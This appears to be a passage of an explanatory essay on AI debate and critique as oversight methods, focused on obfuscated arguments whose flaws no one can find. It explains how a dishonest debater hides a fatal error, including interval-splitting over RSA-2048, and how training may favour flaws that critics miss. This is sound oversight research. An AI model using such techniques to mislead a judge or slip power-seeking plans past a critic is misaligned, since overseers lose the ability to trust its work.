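# When no one can find the flaw: obfuscated arguments in AI debate and in chains of critique

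## What a report of no flaw is worth, and what debate and critique promised in 2018

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Developers improve language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a judge scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The judge may be a person or a weaker model standing in for one. If the judge cannot tell a correct eighty-page proof from a subtly broken one, it will reward both, and training will favour proofs that look correct.

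In 2018 researchers proposed two ways to use AI to help the judge. In critique, a critic (a person or a model) searches the work for flaws and reports to the judge. In debate, two AI systems argue before the judge in a zero-sum game. Both depend on what the judge may conclude when a search for flaws finds none. Deciding this has proved harder than it looked, chiefly because of obfuscated arguments, which support a false conclusion and contain a flaw that neither side can locate, even if both know it exists.

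### Flaw claims and no-flaw reports

Suppose a critic reads a long program and reports that the loop on line 212 runs once too often. The judge can check this in a few minutes by tracing the loop by hand, even if the critic needed a week to find it. If the critic instead reports finding no flaw, the judge has no specific line to check. Confirming the report would mean repeating the whole search, and the judge wanted a critic because it couldn't do that search itself. The judge can therefore easily expose a false claim of a flaw, but can't tell a false no-flaw report from a true one.

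The report is still evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives its weight. Let p be the chance that the work has a flaw before anyone looks. Let m be the miss rate, the probability that the critic reports no flaw when there is one, and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that the critic claims a flaw in sound work. Then

P(flaw | no-flaw report) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The term pm is the probability that the work is flawed and the critic misses the flaw, and (1 − p)(1 − f) is the probability that the work is sound and the critic passes it. Suppose p = 0.3 and f = 0. If the miss rate m is 0.1, a no-flaw report lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 4% (0.03 divided by 0.73). If m is 0.9, the chance only falls to about 28% (0.27 divided by 0.97). False alarms weaken the report a little further. With m = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the chance stays at exactly 30%, because the critic reports no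 flaw 90% of the time whether or not the work is flawed. A no-flaw report lowers the chance of a flaw only when m is smaller than 1 − f.

The judge cannot tell from the report which of these cases applies, so the judge has to learn m from somewhere else. Measured values vary widely. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in recent scientific papers, and reviewers built on a single frontier model caught from about 12% to 81% of them. These rates are a poor guide to flaws that nobody can locate, because somebody always knows where a planted error is. A critic can also miss a flaw because it doesn't report what it knows. Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found signs that even large models have relevant knowledge that they do not, or cannot, put into a critique.

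The miss rate m also depends on the author, because an author who wants flawed work to pass can choose flaws that the critic is likely to miss. Suppose a critic misses 10% of obvious flaws and 90% of subtle ones, and in ordinary work nine flaws in ten are obvious. Its average miss rate is then 18%, and with p = 0.3 a no-flaw report leaves about a 7% chance of a flaw. If a dishonest author makes only subtle mistakes, the miss rate rises to 90% and the chance of a flaw to 28%, close to the 30% it was before the report, while the judge still believes it is 7%. This can happen even if the author doesn't intend it, because training that rewards whatever passes the critic will tend to favour the kinds of flaw that the critic misses.

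### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed changing the critic's incentives. In its game, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to some limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Because one agent's win is the other's loss, each has an incentive to find and point out flaws in the other's argument.

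Debate does not require either agent to lie. Both may give the same answer, and the hope is that after enough training each does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. For convenience, analyses and experiments can assign an honest debater to argue for the correct answer and a dishonest debater to argue for a wrong one. The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

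Their running example is a debate between two agents, Alice and Bob, about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It should not end just because the judge feels sure, since at each stage here the judge would have felt sure and then heard a new consideration. OpenAI, in its public summary of the proposal, described the same process as narrowing to simpler and simpler factual disputes, until one is simple enough to judge directly.

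The holiday debate leaves out most of what bears on the choice, such as beaches, prices and the weather in Alaska in summer. Irving and colleagues intended this. The full case for an answer is a tree in which every claim has supporting claims and possible objections, each of those has its own, and the whole is far too large for a person to read. A debate follows one path from the root of this tree to a leaf. The path can stand for the whole tree because Bob picks it. If any branch of Alice's argument is unsound, he leads her there and wins; otherwise, she survives wherever he leads her. So when Bob has picked the branch he thinks weakest and it holds, the judge has some reason to trust the branches that the debate didn't cover.

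For this to work, a single flaw has to be enough to lose the debate. Competitive human debating has the opposite convention and penalises a speaker who leaves any of the opponent's points unanswered. Irving and colleagues expected judges to find their rule unintuitive, because a judge may still want to believe Bob's moving point after Alice shows that his weaker one was misleading. Arguments that add up many pieces of weak evidence also need extra care, because no single piece has to be right. For those, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

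Beth Barnes, who later ran human trials of debate at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP that a judge who reads a transcript and sees one side win has evidence for that side's answer only on the assumption that the other side really raised the relevant criticisms. The formula above shows the same dependence on the opponent. Rewarding the opponent should lower m wherever m was high because the opponent was unwilling or didn't try hard enough, but it doesn't help with flaws the opponent is unable to find.

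### The complexity result and its unlimited debaters

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. They then asked which questions such a judge can settle correctly if the debaters play perfectly.

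With no debaters at all, H has to answer by itself, which covers the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Let one agent speak once and the class becomes NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check once somebody has produced them. A completed sudoku is a familiar case. Let a second agent reply and the judge can settle questions of the form

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

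which reads: for the question q, is there a statement x by Alice such that, whatever reply y Bob gives, the judge still sides with Alice? These questions form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes that most theorists believe grow strictly harder at every step. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula and moves the debate up one level. If the number of turns may itself grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves is in PSPACE, and so is the simulation of a deterministic physical process for exponentially many steps. In plain words, a judge who can do only quick checks could in principle get right answers to questions that might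 take exponentially long to work out.

One of their examples is counting primes. If Alice claims there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168, she must also give the count up to 500. She correctly gives 95, which commits her to 74 in the upper half, where there are 73. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice splits it at 750 and correctly gives 37 for the lower part, which commits her to 37 between 751 and 1,000, where there are 36. Bob challenges that part. Because the parts must add up to the whole, a false total always leaves a false part, and after about ten halvings Alice and Bob are disputing a single number. The judge does some additions and tests that number for primality.

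Bob has to know the true counts to tell which half contains the lie. This is easy for numbers up to 1,000. For numbers of 200 binary digits, the debate still needs only about 200 halvings, but the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take Bob on the order of 2^100 steps, far beyond any computer. The theorem still covers this case because it assumes debaters with unlimited computation and a limited judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledged both idealisations, called the complexity results analogies, and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later wrote that the main limit of the original framework is that the honest side may have to simulate exponentially many steps.

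*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sharpens the earlier result by counting how many bits of a debate the judge needs to read. It proves that a number proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for everything that debate can efficiently decide. In the basic method, Alice writes out an entire computation as a circuit of elementary operations, giving the value of every gate. Bob either accepts it or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then that gate and its two inputs, which comes to 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. If Bob accepts, the judge can rely on his report of no flaw because he was able to check every gate. The debaters in this model are still all-powerful, so the result reduces how much the judge must read but not how much work the honest debater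 must do.

### What the 2018 authors tested and worried about

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in natural language, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of an image. When the pixels were picked at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two players who could see the whole image each committed to a digit, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge then picked the true digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the lying player did not have to commit to a digit and could win on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games and 59.7% of the four-pixel games.

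This is decent evidence that a weak judge gains from having opponents select what it sees. It is much weaker evidence about missed flaws, because the players could see the full picture and searched thousands of continuations before each move, so the honest player almost always had something to point to.

The worries listed in the paper come closer to the later problem. Irving and colleagues imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. Because she called it the first, she cannot then reject earlier statements one after another. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow their disagreement to an inference so small that the judge can check its logic without understanding the terms. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked whether an agent might slip in a statement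 that looks logical but hides a flaw the other agent fails to point out.

"AI safety via debate" also notes that debate needs opponents of matched strength, since a much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Training one model against a copy of itself gives both sides the same abilities, but it does not guarantee that finding a flaw is as easy as planting one. The paper also describes how training might cycle. Both agents might become honest and, with no lies to practise on, lose the skill of catching them. One of them could then return to lying and win for a while. During that last stage, the opponent's miss rate would be higher even though the rules and the judge had not changed.

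### Recursive reward modelling and the critique ladder

Later in 2018, a group based mainly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a related scheme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). It builds on reward modelling, in which a network learns to predict a user's feedback and then supplies the reward for training an agent. This works as long as the user can evaluate what the agent does. For work the user can't evaluate alone, the group proposed applying the method recursively. The user first trains an agent A₁ on tasks simple enough to evaluate directly. A₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of a more capable agent A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on.

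Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the development of the characters, and each of these jobs is easier than writing the book. In another example, an agent runs experiments and writes research papers, and a second agent reviews its work. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They noted that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because evaluating a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question. They thought that asking for an explanation along with the answer would make evaluation the easier task again.

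The helper tasks also have to cover every aspect of the work. If no helper looks at some aspect, training can push it in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another criticise the proposal by naming what it leaves out. Like the debate paper, they drew a parallel with alternating quantifiers, with each level of helpers adding one quantifier. They left open whether a small mistake by A₁ grows into a larger one in A₂. If one could bound the accumulation of errors, they wrote, the case for trusting the whole hierarchy would resemble a proof by induction.

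When the help consists of criticism, recursion produces a critique ladder: a critic examines the work, another critic examines the critique, and so on, with a judge at the top. Irving and colleagues had already sketched the idea in their introduction, where they observed that flaws may be too hard to judge, that flaws can have flaws of their own, and so on upwards; they presented debate as the natural limit of this series. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave the ladder a formal definition. For a question Q, a first-level critic receives two candidate responses R₁ and R₂ and returns a rationale with its own answer. A second-level critic receives the question, both responses and two first-level critiques, and does the same. The critic at level n sees everything below it:

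Cⁿ(Q, R₁, R₂, …, C₁ⁿ⁻¹, C₂ⁿ⁻¹) → (Tⁿ, Aⁿ),

where T is the rationale and A the answer. Wen and colleagues put forward the hypothesis that each level is easier than the one below. Reviewing a complex proof is hard, they reasoned, but assessing somebody's review of it is more manageable, because the review has already identified the key steps.

That reasoning is persuasive when a critique names a specific flaw. Suppose the first critic claims an error in step 40 and the second critic explains why step 40 is correct. The judge then only has to settle a dispute about one step. A later critique can also correct an earlier one. Suppose the first critic wrongly reports no flaw, and the second critic objects that the first overlooked a sign error in step 112. This replaces a report the judge could not check with a claim about one line, which the judge can check.

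If the second critic finds nothing either, the hypothesis no longer has a basis, because a no-flaw report identifies no key steps. Assessing the report means searching the work again, which is as hard at the second level as at the first. The judge at the top receives a no-flaw report about a no-flaw report. Extra critics help if their misses are independent, because their miss rates then multiply. With p = 0.3 and no false alarms, no-flaw reports from two independent critics who each miss 10% of flaws leave a chance of about 0.4% that the work is flawed. If each misses 90%, the chance is about 26%, only slightly lower than with one such critic. If both critics are copies of the same model, or no available method would find the flaw, they are likely to miss it together, and the second report adds almost no information.

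The ladder also leaves open how to reward a critic for finding nothing. In Leike and colleagues' scheme, the user trains the helper by judging its help. Rewarding every no-flaw report teaches critics to stop looking, while never rewarding one teaches them to invent flaws. Debate handles this more neatly because the critic's reward depends on who wins, so the judge need not estimate how hard anyone searched. But the judge must still reach a verdict, even when the critic has nothing definite to offer.

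### Soundness and completeness

Computer scientists assess procedures of this kind by two standards. A procedure is sound if wrong answers do not win, and complete if right answers can win. For example, an office that reimburses every travel claim unless its auditor identifies a false receipt has a complete procedure, because honest staff always get their money, but the procedure is sound only if the auditor can spot forgeries. If the office instead refuses any claim on the auditor's general suspicion, it can stop forgers, but an auditor who dislikes a colleague can also block honest claims. The office could easily meet one standard alone, completeness by paying every claim or soundness by paying none.

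Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, stated both conditions for debate using two numbers, c above one half and s below it. Suppose Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. The protocol has completeness c if, whenever the claim is true, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. It has soundness s if, whenever the claim is false, an honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge accepts it to at most s, whatever Alice does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between the two probabilities. The honest player must meet these conditions with a fixed amount of computation, while the dishonest player can use an unlimited amount. Soundness therefore requires Bob to have a way to win within his computation limit against every false claim, however well Alice argues for it.

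They also described how the system would be used after training, when no human judges the debates and users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. Acceptance is then the default verdict, and it is only as reliable as Bob is at catching flaws in whatever Alice chooses to produce. In the interview with Filan, Barnes gave a case with higher stakes than expenses. One model proposes a plan, and a second objects that the plan's real purpose is to gain power for the first. If the second model can substantiate the objection, the overseer rejects the plan and training discourages such plans. If it cannot, and the plan otherwise looks good, the overseer accepts. Under this rule, a critic who is right about the plan but cannot show where it goes wrong loses. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest human debaters could often force honest ones into this position.

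## 2019 to 2020: human debates in which no one could find the error

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people in place of AI systems. In *Writeup*, their account of those months, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared the problem to hiring a physicist. A layperson who pays for whichever answers look best will get lazy and incorrect ones. If rules could give the physicist a reason to be honest, developers could try similar rules on models that know more than their judges. The team expected trouble with models too if no rules worked on people.

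### Physics questions and lay judges

The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. It had first planned to measure whether a debate helped judges more than a single explanation did, but moved to the 90% target because it wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage.

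The judges had to be careful readers who could not answer the questions alone. Workers hired online often paid little attention, so the team wrote a screening test. According to Barnes and Christiano, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one problem wrong on a physics quiz that was much easier than the debate questions.

### Failures that new rules could fix

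In the earliest debates, the debaters took turns writing short free-text passages. The dishonest debater could often avoid a question by pretending not to understand it or by asking another one. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density were uneven. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then demanded an explanation of something else. Even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably pick the right side.

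The team responded by making debates recursive. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four claims and objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Debaters could no longer change the subject, but they could still exploit vague words. One dishonest argument claimed that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this does not make the water spill over. If it includes the air bubble, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater could adopt whichever meaning protected the step under attack.

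The remedy was cross-examination, in which the rules save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which step is under attack. If it consistently gives one meaning, the honest debater attacks the step which that meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so the human version replayed the debate from an earlier point whenever an answer surprised the opponent. Another version used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, cross-examination extends the 2018 result of Irving and colleagues from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that most theorists believe is larger.

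A dishonest debater could keep steering the debate back to the same pointless question until time ran out, so Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times and recover the points by winning. A dishonest debater who is attacking a sound argument loses points without finding a mistake. Debaters could also make claims that were each true but misleading together, so the rules let the opponent debate whether the claims supported the answer.

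Uncertain claims needed a different scoring rule. Suppose an honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced this with a logarithmic rule, under which each debater scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one 98% of the time and about 5.3 points less the other 2%, so the honest debater does better on average.

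They also let debaters make their probabilities depend on earlier answers. An honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true, but not which one is false. Giving each a 50% chance would not show this, so the debater can instead give A 50%, and B 0% if A is true.

### An argument too big for either debater

Most of these rules rely on what the debaters know. Barnes told Filan that the debaters know which line of attack will expose a lie, whereas a judge would have to guess. The team had already encountered a case in 2019 in which the honest debater did not know which line of attack to choose.

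The debate was about whether one of two pipes squirts water farther than the other, and Barnes played both sides. Barnes was confident that without friction the two jets must travel equally far, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, by which the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had a higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. Playing the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but could not say where. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

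The judge could instead have compared the whole Bernoulli argument with the whole perpetual-motion argument, and might well have preferred the simpler one. Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on this because they thought judges in an unfamiliar field would be better at settling one very small claim than at weighing two large arguments. The pipe debate alone is weak evidence of a general problem, since a specialist in fluids might have found the error quickly. But it does show that someone can have a good reason to reject a conclusion even if that reason doesn't help them find the bad step.

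In August 2020 the team still expected honest debaters to win once they had practised. Barnes published a call for people who were good at physics, argument and deception to try to beat them in debates where judges would have five minutes for the final round. By December Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and that they had no fix for this problem. They credited Irving and others with raising the general problem years earlier, and added that people could frequently create it in ordinary language, about ordinary physics, in ways that seemed hard to tell from honest debating.

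Their definition describes two kinds of argument that look alike to a judge. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and:

- a small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid;
- the argument is so large that going through it in any naive way is unlikely to turn up a flaw;
- neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can do no better than say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

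In the matching honest argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is right, and:

- the argument is so complex and conjunctive that even a relatively small number of flaws could invalidate it;
- it is so large that nobody could feasibly find one of those flaws by searching at random;
- the dishonest debater claims that it contains enough flaws to invalidate it, but says that it is impossible to tell where they are.

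Barnes and Christiano add another condition: the honest debater must be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. The opponent may in fact have missed it, the honest debater may not know whether the opponent would have found it, or the honest debater may know that the opponent would have found it but be unable to explain why to the judge. In each case, the judge has no good estimate of how often the opponent misses flaws.

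### Why each side can say "somewhere, but I cannot say where"

An honest debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw, because people often have reasons for a conclusion that don't depend on the argument's steps. A physicist can rule out a whole class of answers because they would allow perpetual motion, without examining the pressure at any point in a pipe. The physicist may also have solved hundreds of similar problems and have a reliable sense of what the answer should be. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justifiably 90% confident in far more conclusions than they could justify to a layperson with a step-by-step argument written in a reasonable time. A dishonest opponent can then build an argument from steps that the expert's experience doesn't help to check.

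A dishonest debater facing an honest argument can say the same thing without any such knowledge. "There is a mistake in there, but it is too long for me to find" sounds reasonable when the argument really is long. The debater needs only a small doubt about each step to cast doubt on the conclusion. If an argument has 30 steps that must all be right, and the debater gives each an independent 96% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 29% chance (0.96 multiplied by itself 30 times). With 60 steps and only 1% doubt about each, it has about a 55% chance. The judge may find none of these doubts absurd, although together they make the conclusion look doubtful or even unlikely.

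Checking a step does little to help the judge tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because any step the judge checks is correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one. One debater says flaws are unlikely enough for the judge to trust the argument, the other disagrees, and both can appear to be speaking in good faith.

Changing the default verdict does not solve the problem. If judges rejected long arguments just because they might contain a flaw, they would block honest arguments as well as obfuscated ones, so the protocol would gain soundness but lose completeness. Calling such debates a draw does not help much either. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

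Barnes and Christiano expected the same difficulty in iterated amplification, a related method in which a person or model answers a hard question by dividing it into smaller ones and passing these to copies of itself. A division can include questions that the copies cannot answer. An overseer cannot always tell such a division from one that leads to the right answer without examining the whole tree of questions.

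### The physics trees

To show the problem in practice, Barnes and Christiano published argument trees for three of the physics questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The nodes beneath it are subquestions whose dishonest answers are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above. In one tree, the dishonest answer "It speeds up" is supported by two subquestions, each with the dishonest answer "yes", and further subquestions support those. The tree fails if a dishonest answer does not follow from the ones beneath it, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one.

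Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except by looking at every node. At all the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake. A reader who studied the tree about the ball noticed the same uncertainty in the honest debater's probabilities, which spread doubt equally across every part, as if the debater knew only that the conclusion was false. An honest debater in this position has no better reason to attack one branch than another, and once the debate moves into a sound branch, the dishonest side is defending true claims.

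Barnes and Christiano then set out two honest arguments for comparison. The one for a question called "Switch" already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement at any leaf (an end point the judge would have to decide) was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

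The logarithmic scoring rule illustrates how a requirement like this arises. Suppose the honest debater gives a step a 99.9% chance of being right and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. The honest debater then scores better on average only if the judge puts the chance above about 98.9%. If the dishonest debater says 98%, the threshold rises to about 99.4%. A careful layperson who is 97% sure of a correct step in unfamiliar physics would therefore side with the dishonest debater.

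The honest argument for "Three bergs", another iceberg question, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had been asked about node 9, because the node's author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. To fix this, the author had to restructure that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air. So an honest argument for a correct answer can also contain real faults, and a judge who finds one cannot conclude that the answer is wrong.

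These trees may give only limited support for a general conclusion. The researchers built them, and Barnes and Christiano don't report how often obfuscated arguments beat trained honest debaters before the screened judges. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not established the effect in a way that should convince other people. The trees are good evidence that people who understood these puzzles well could write arguments whose flaws they could not easily find themselves. They are much weaker evidence about whether a fresh expert of equal ability would also fail to find the flaws, or how often a judge would be fooled.

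All the trees were also about physics. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, but they did not try law, medicine or software. They gave some examples from free-text debates, where the benefit to the dishonest side was less clear because it could already use evasion and ambiguity. Shah (2021), in *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice, and suspected that general techniques for making models robust might deal with it. A human trial could also understate the danger, since models might be better than people at constructing these arguments. Years later, while discussing a newer debate protocol, Irving still hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments.

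### Attempts to tell the two kinds apart

Judges could not rely on length to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument has to be long and conjunctive to hide its flaw, but the honest trees were also long and fairly conjunctive, and an error in any one of many nodes could have undermined them. Limiting length would give some protection, but it would also exclude correct answers that have no short justification a layperson can follow, which are the answers judges most need help with.

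An unnatural structure might be a better sign of a dishonest argument. A dishonest debater starts with a false answer and then builds an elaborate tree of arguments for it, so the arguments differ from the debater's real reasons. Barnes and Christiano replied that honest arguments often differ from the debater's real reasons too. An expert may reach an answer through shortcuts and instincts that a layperson has no grounds to trust. In a debate, the expert must either justify the shortcuts or set out the long version, which may look just as contrived as the dishonest tree.

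One reader proposed letting the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument looks obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step. It would work where the honest debater can explain what is suspicious. In a simplified example about factoring a large number, they accepted that the debater might persuade the judge that an error in the honest proof would be much easier to find than the number's factors. But they feared that in physics the honest debater's only reason might be that, after many similar problems, one approach feels clean and another feels messy. The debater would have to prove to a layperson that this feeling is reliable, using evidence from years of half-forgotten problems.

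The argument may therefore succeed even if it looks suspicious to an expert, as long as it doesn't look suspicious to the judge. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics, a complicated argument about forces might seem suspicious to someone who knows that energy arguments are usually simpler. In quantum physics, Barnes would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

Barnes and Christiano hoped that another method, imitative generalisation, could make this kind of learned judgement available to the judge. In Barnes's example, people who know nothing about dog breeds have to label photographs of dogs. A computer searches for written instructions that help them label a training set correctly, and they also rate how plausible the instructions seem in advance. "A husky is a fluffy, wolf-like dog" and "a husky is a picture with snow in it" may fit the training photographs equally well,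 but people find the first more plausible. They then use the chosen instructions to label new photographs. In a physics debate, the equivalent would be a tested set of rules about which approaches tend to go wrong, so that the honest debater need not defend an instinct from scratch each time. Barnes said the team had no version that seemed likely to work in practice. The hardest part was finding a form for such knowledge that people could understand and that a computer could search as efficiently as it trains a neural network.

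## How an argument with an unfindable flaw is built, and what random checks catch

A better physicist might have found the errors in the physics trees. Arithmetic and formal logic provide clearer cases because anyone can count the steps, confirm that exactly one is false, and work out how much effort it takes to find it.

### A number whose factors nobody can find

By Fermat's little theorem, if an odd number n is prime, then dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation doesn't reveal the factors, 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test, a refinement of the same idea, takes a fraction of a second on numbers hundreds of digits long, and when it finds that a number is composite (a product of smaller numbers), the result is certain. Nobody has published a comparably fast way to factor such numbers.

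Barnes and Christiano illustrate this gap with a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that a security company published as a challenge to codebreakers. The honest debater runs a primality test and proves that the test is reliable by showing that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test always identifies composites correctly. The dishonest debater says that the number has no factors, and supports this by picking some number X and claiming that there is no factor below X and none above it. The debater chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side. The smaller factor must lie below the square root of RSA-2048, so if both claims cover only that range, exactly one of them is false.

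*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with more intervals. Alice divides the range into q intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob picks one, Alice divides it into q smaller intervals, and so on. For the number 91 and two intervals, Alice would claim that there is no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. Bob would try a few divisions, find 7, and challenge the second claim. For RSA-2048, the range up to the square root contains about 2^1024 numbers, too many for Bob to try. If he picks an interval without a factor, everything Alice says from then on is true, and she wins.

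Bob can reliably pick the right interval only if he can also factor the number. If he could always tell which half of a range contains the factor, he could keep halving the range and find the factor after about 1,024 halvings. Alice does almost no work, since she only has to name the midpoints.

Factoring became easier in 2026, though not by enough to help Bob. In September, Weis's *RSA-896* (2026) gave the factors of a 270-digit number from the same series of challenges, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. This took about ten days and thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much work, by the usual estimate for the general number field sieve, the best published method for numbers of this size. In November, Google published a paper by its AI system Cogentic with a proof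 that, if correct, improves on a guaranteed bound on factoring time that had stood since 1992. Google had not yet released the files that would let others check the proof by computer. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains that the result would narrow the gap between what mathematicians expected of methods like the sieve and what they could prove, but that it does not break RSA in practice.

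False rumours spread at the end of November that an AI laboratory had cracked RSA-2048. Metz later reported in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody had. That could still change. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that two days earlier a British official had confirmed a new discovery about algorithms in use but declined to say which ones. If someone does factor RSA-2048, a longer number could replace it in the example, unless the new method is fast at every length.

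Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. An error in a proof about a primality test would be fairly easy to find, so failing to find one is evidence that the proof is correct. Failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is no evidence for the argument about intervals, because a factor would be almost impossible to find even though it exists. The miss rate is therefore low for the proof and close to 1 for the intervals, and the honest debater can explain why to the judge. As one reader pointed out, the judge could probably also read the whole proof, but could never go through all the intervals.

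A rule against arguments that deny that something exists in an enormous range might therefore be enough here, but it would not stop arguments that resemble ordinary reasoning. Barnes and Christiano note that even some real proofs have passed as correct for years despite being incorrect.

### Hiding one false statement among 1,024

The general method for building such an argument doesn't require number theory. A debater with an answer to defend looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help support the answer if accepted. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and supports each of those statements in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something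 true or has collected enough false assumptions to make a false answer easy to defend.

Formal logic makes it possible to check that this works. Let F be a false claim that the debater wants to prove, and let A be any statement with a 50% chance of being true, such as "the coin in this sealed box shows heads". The debater claims two things:

- A
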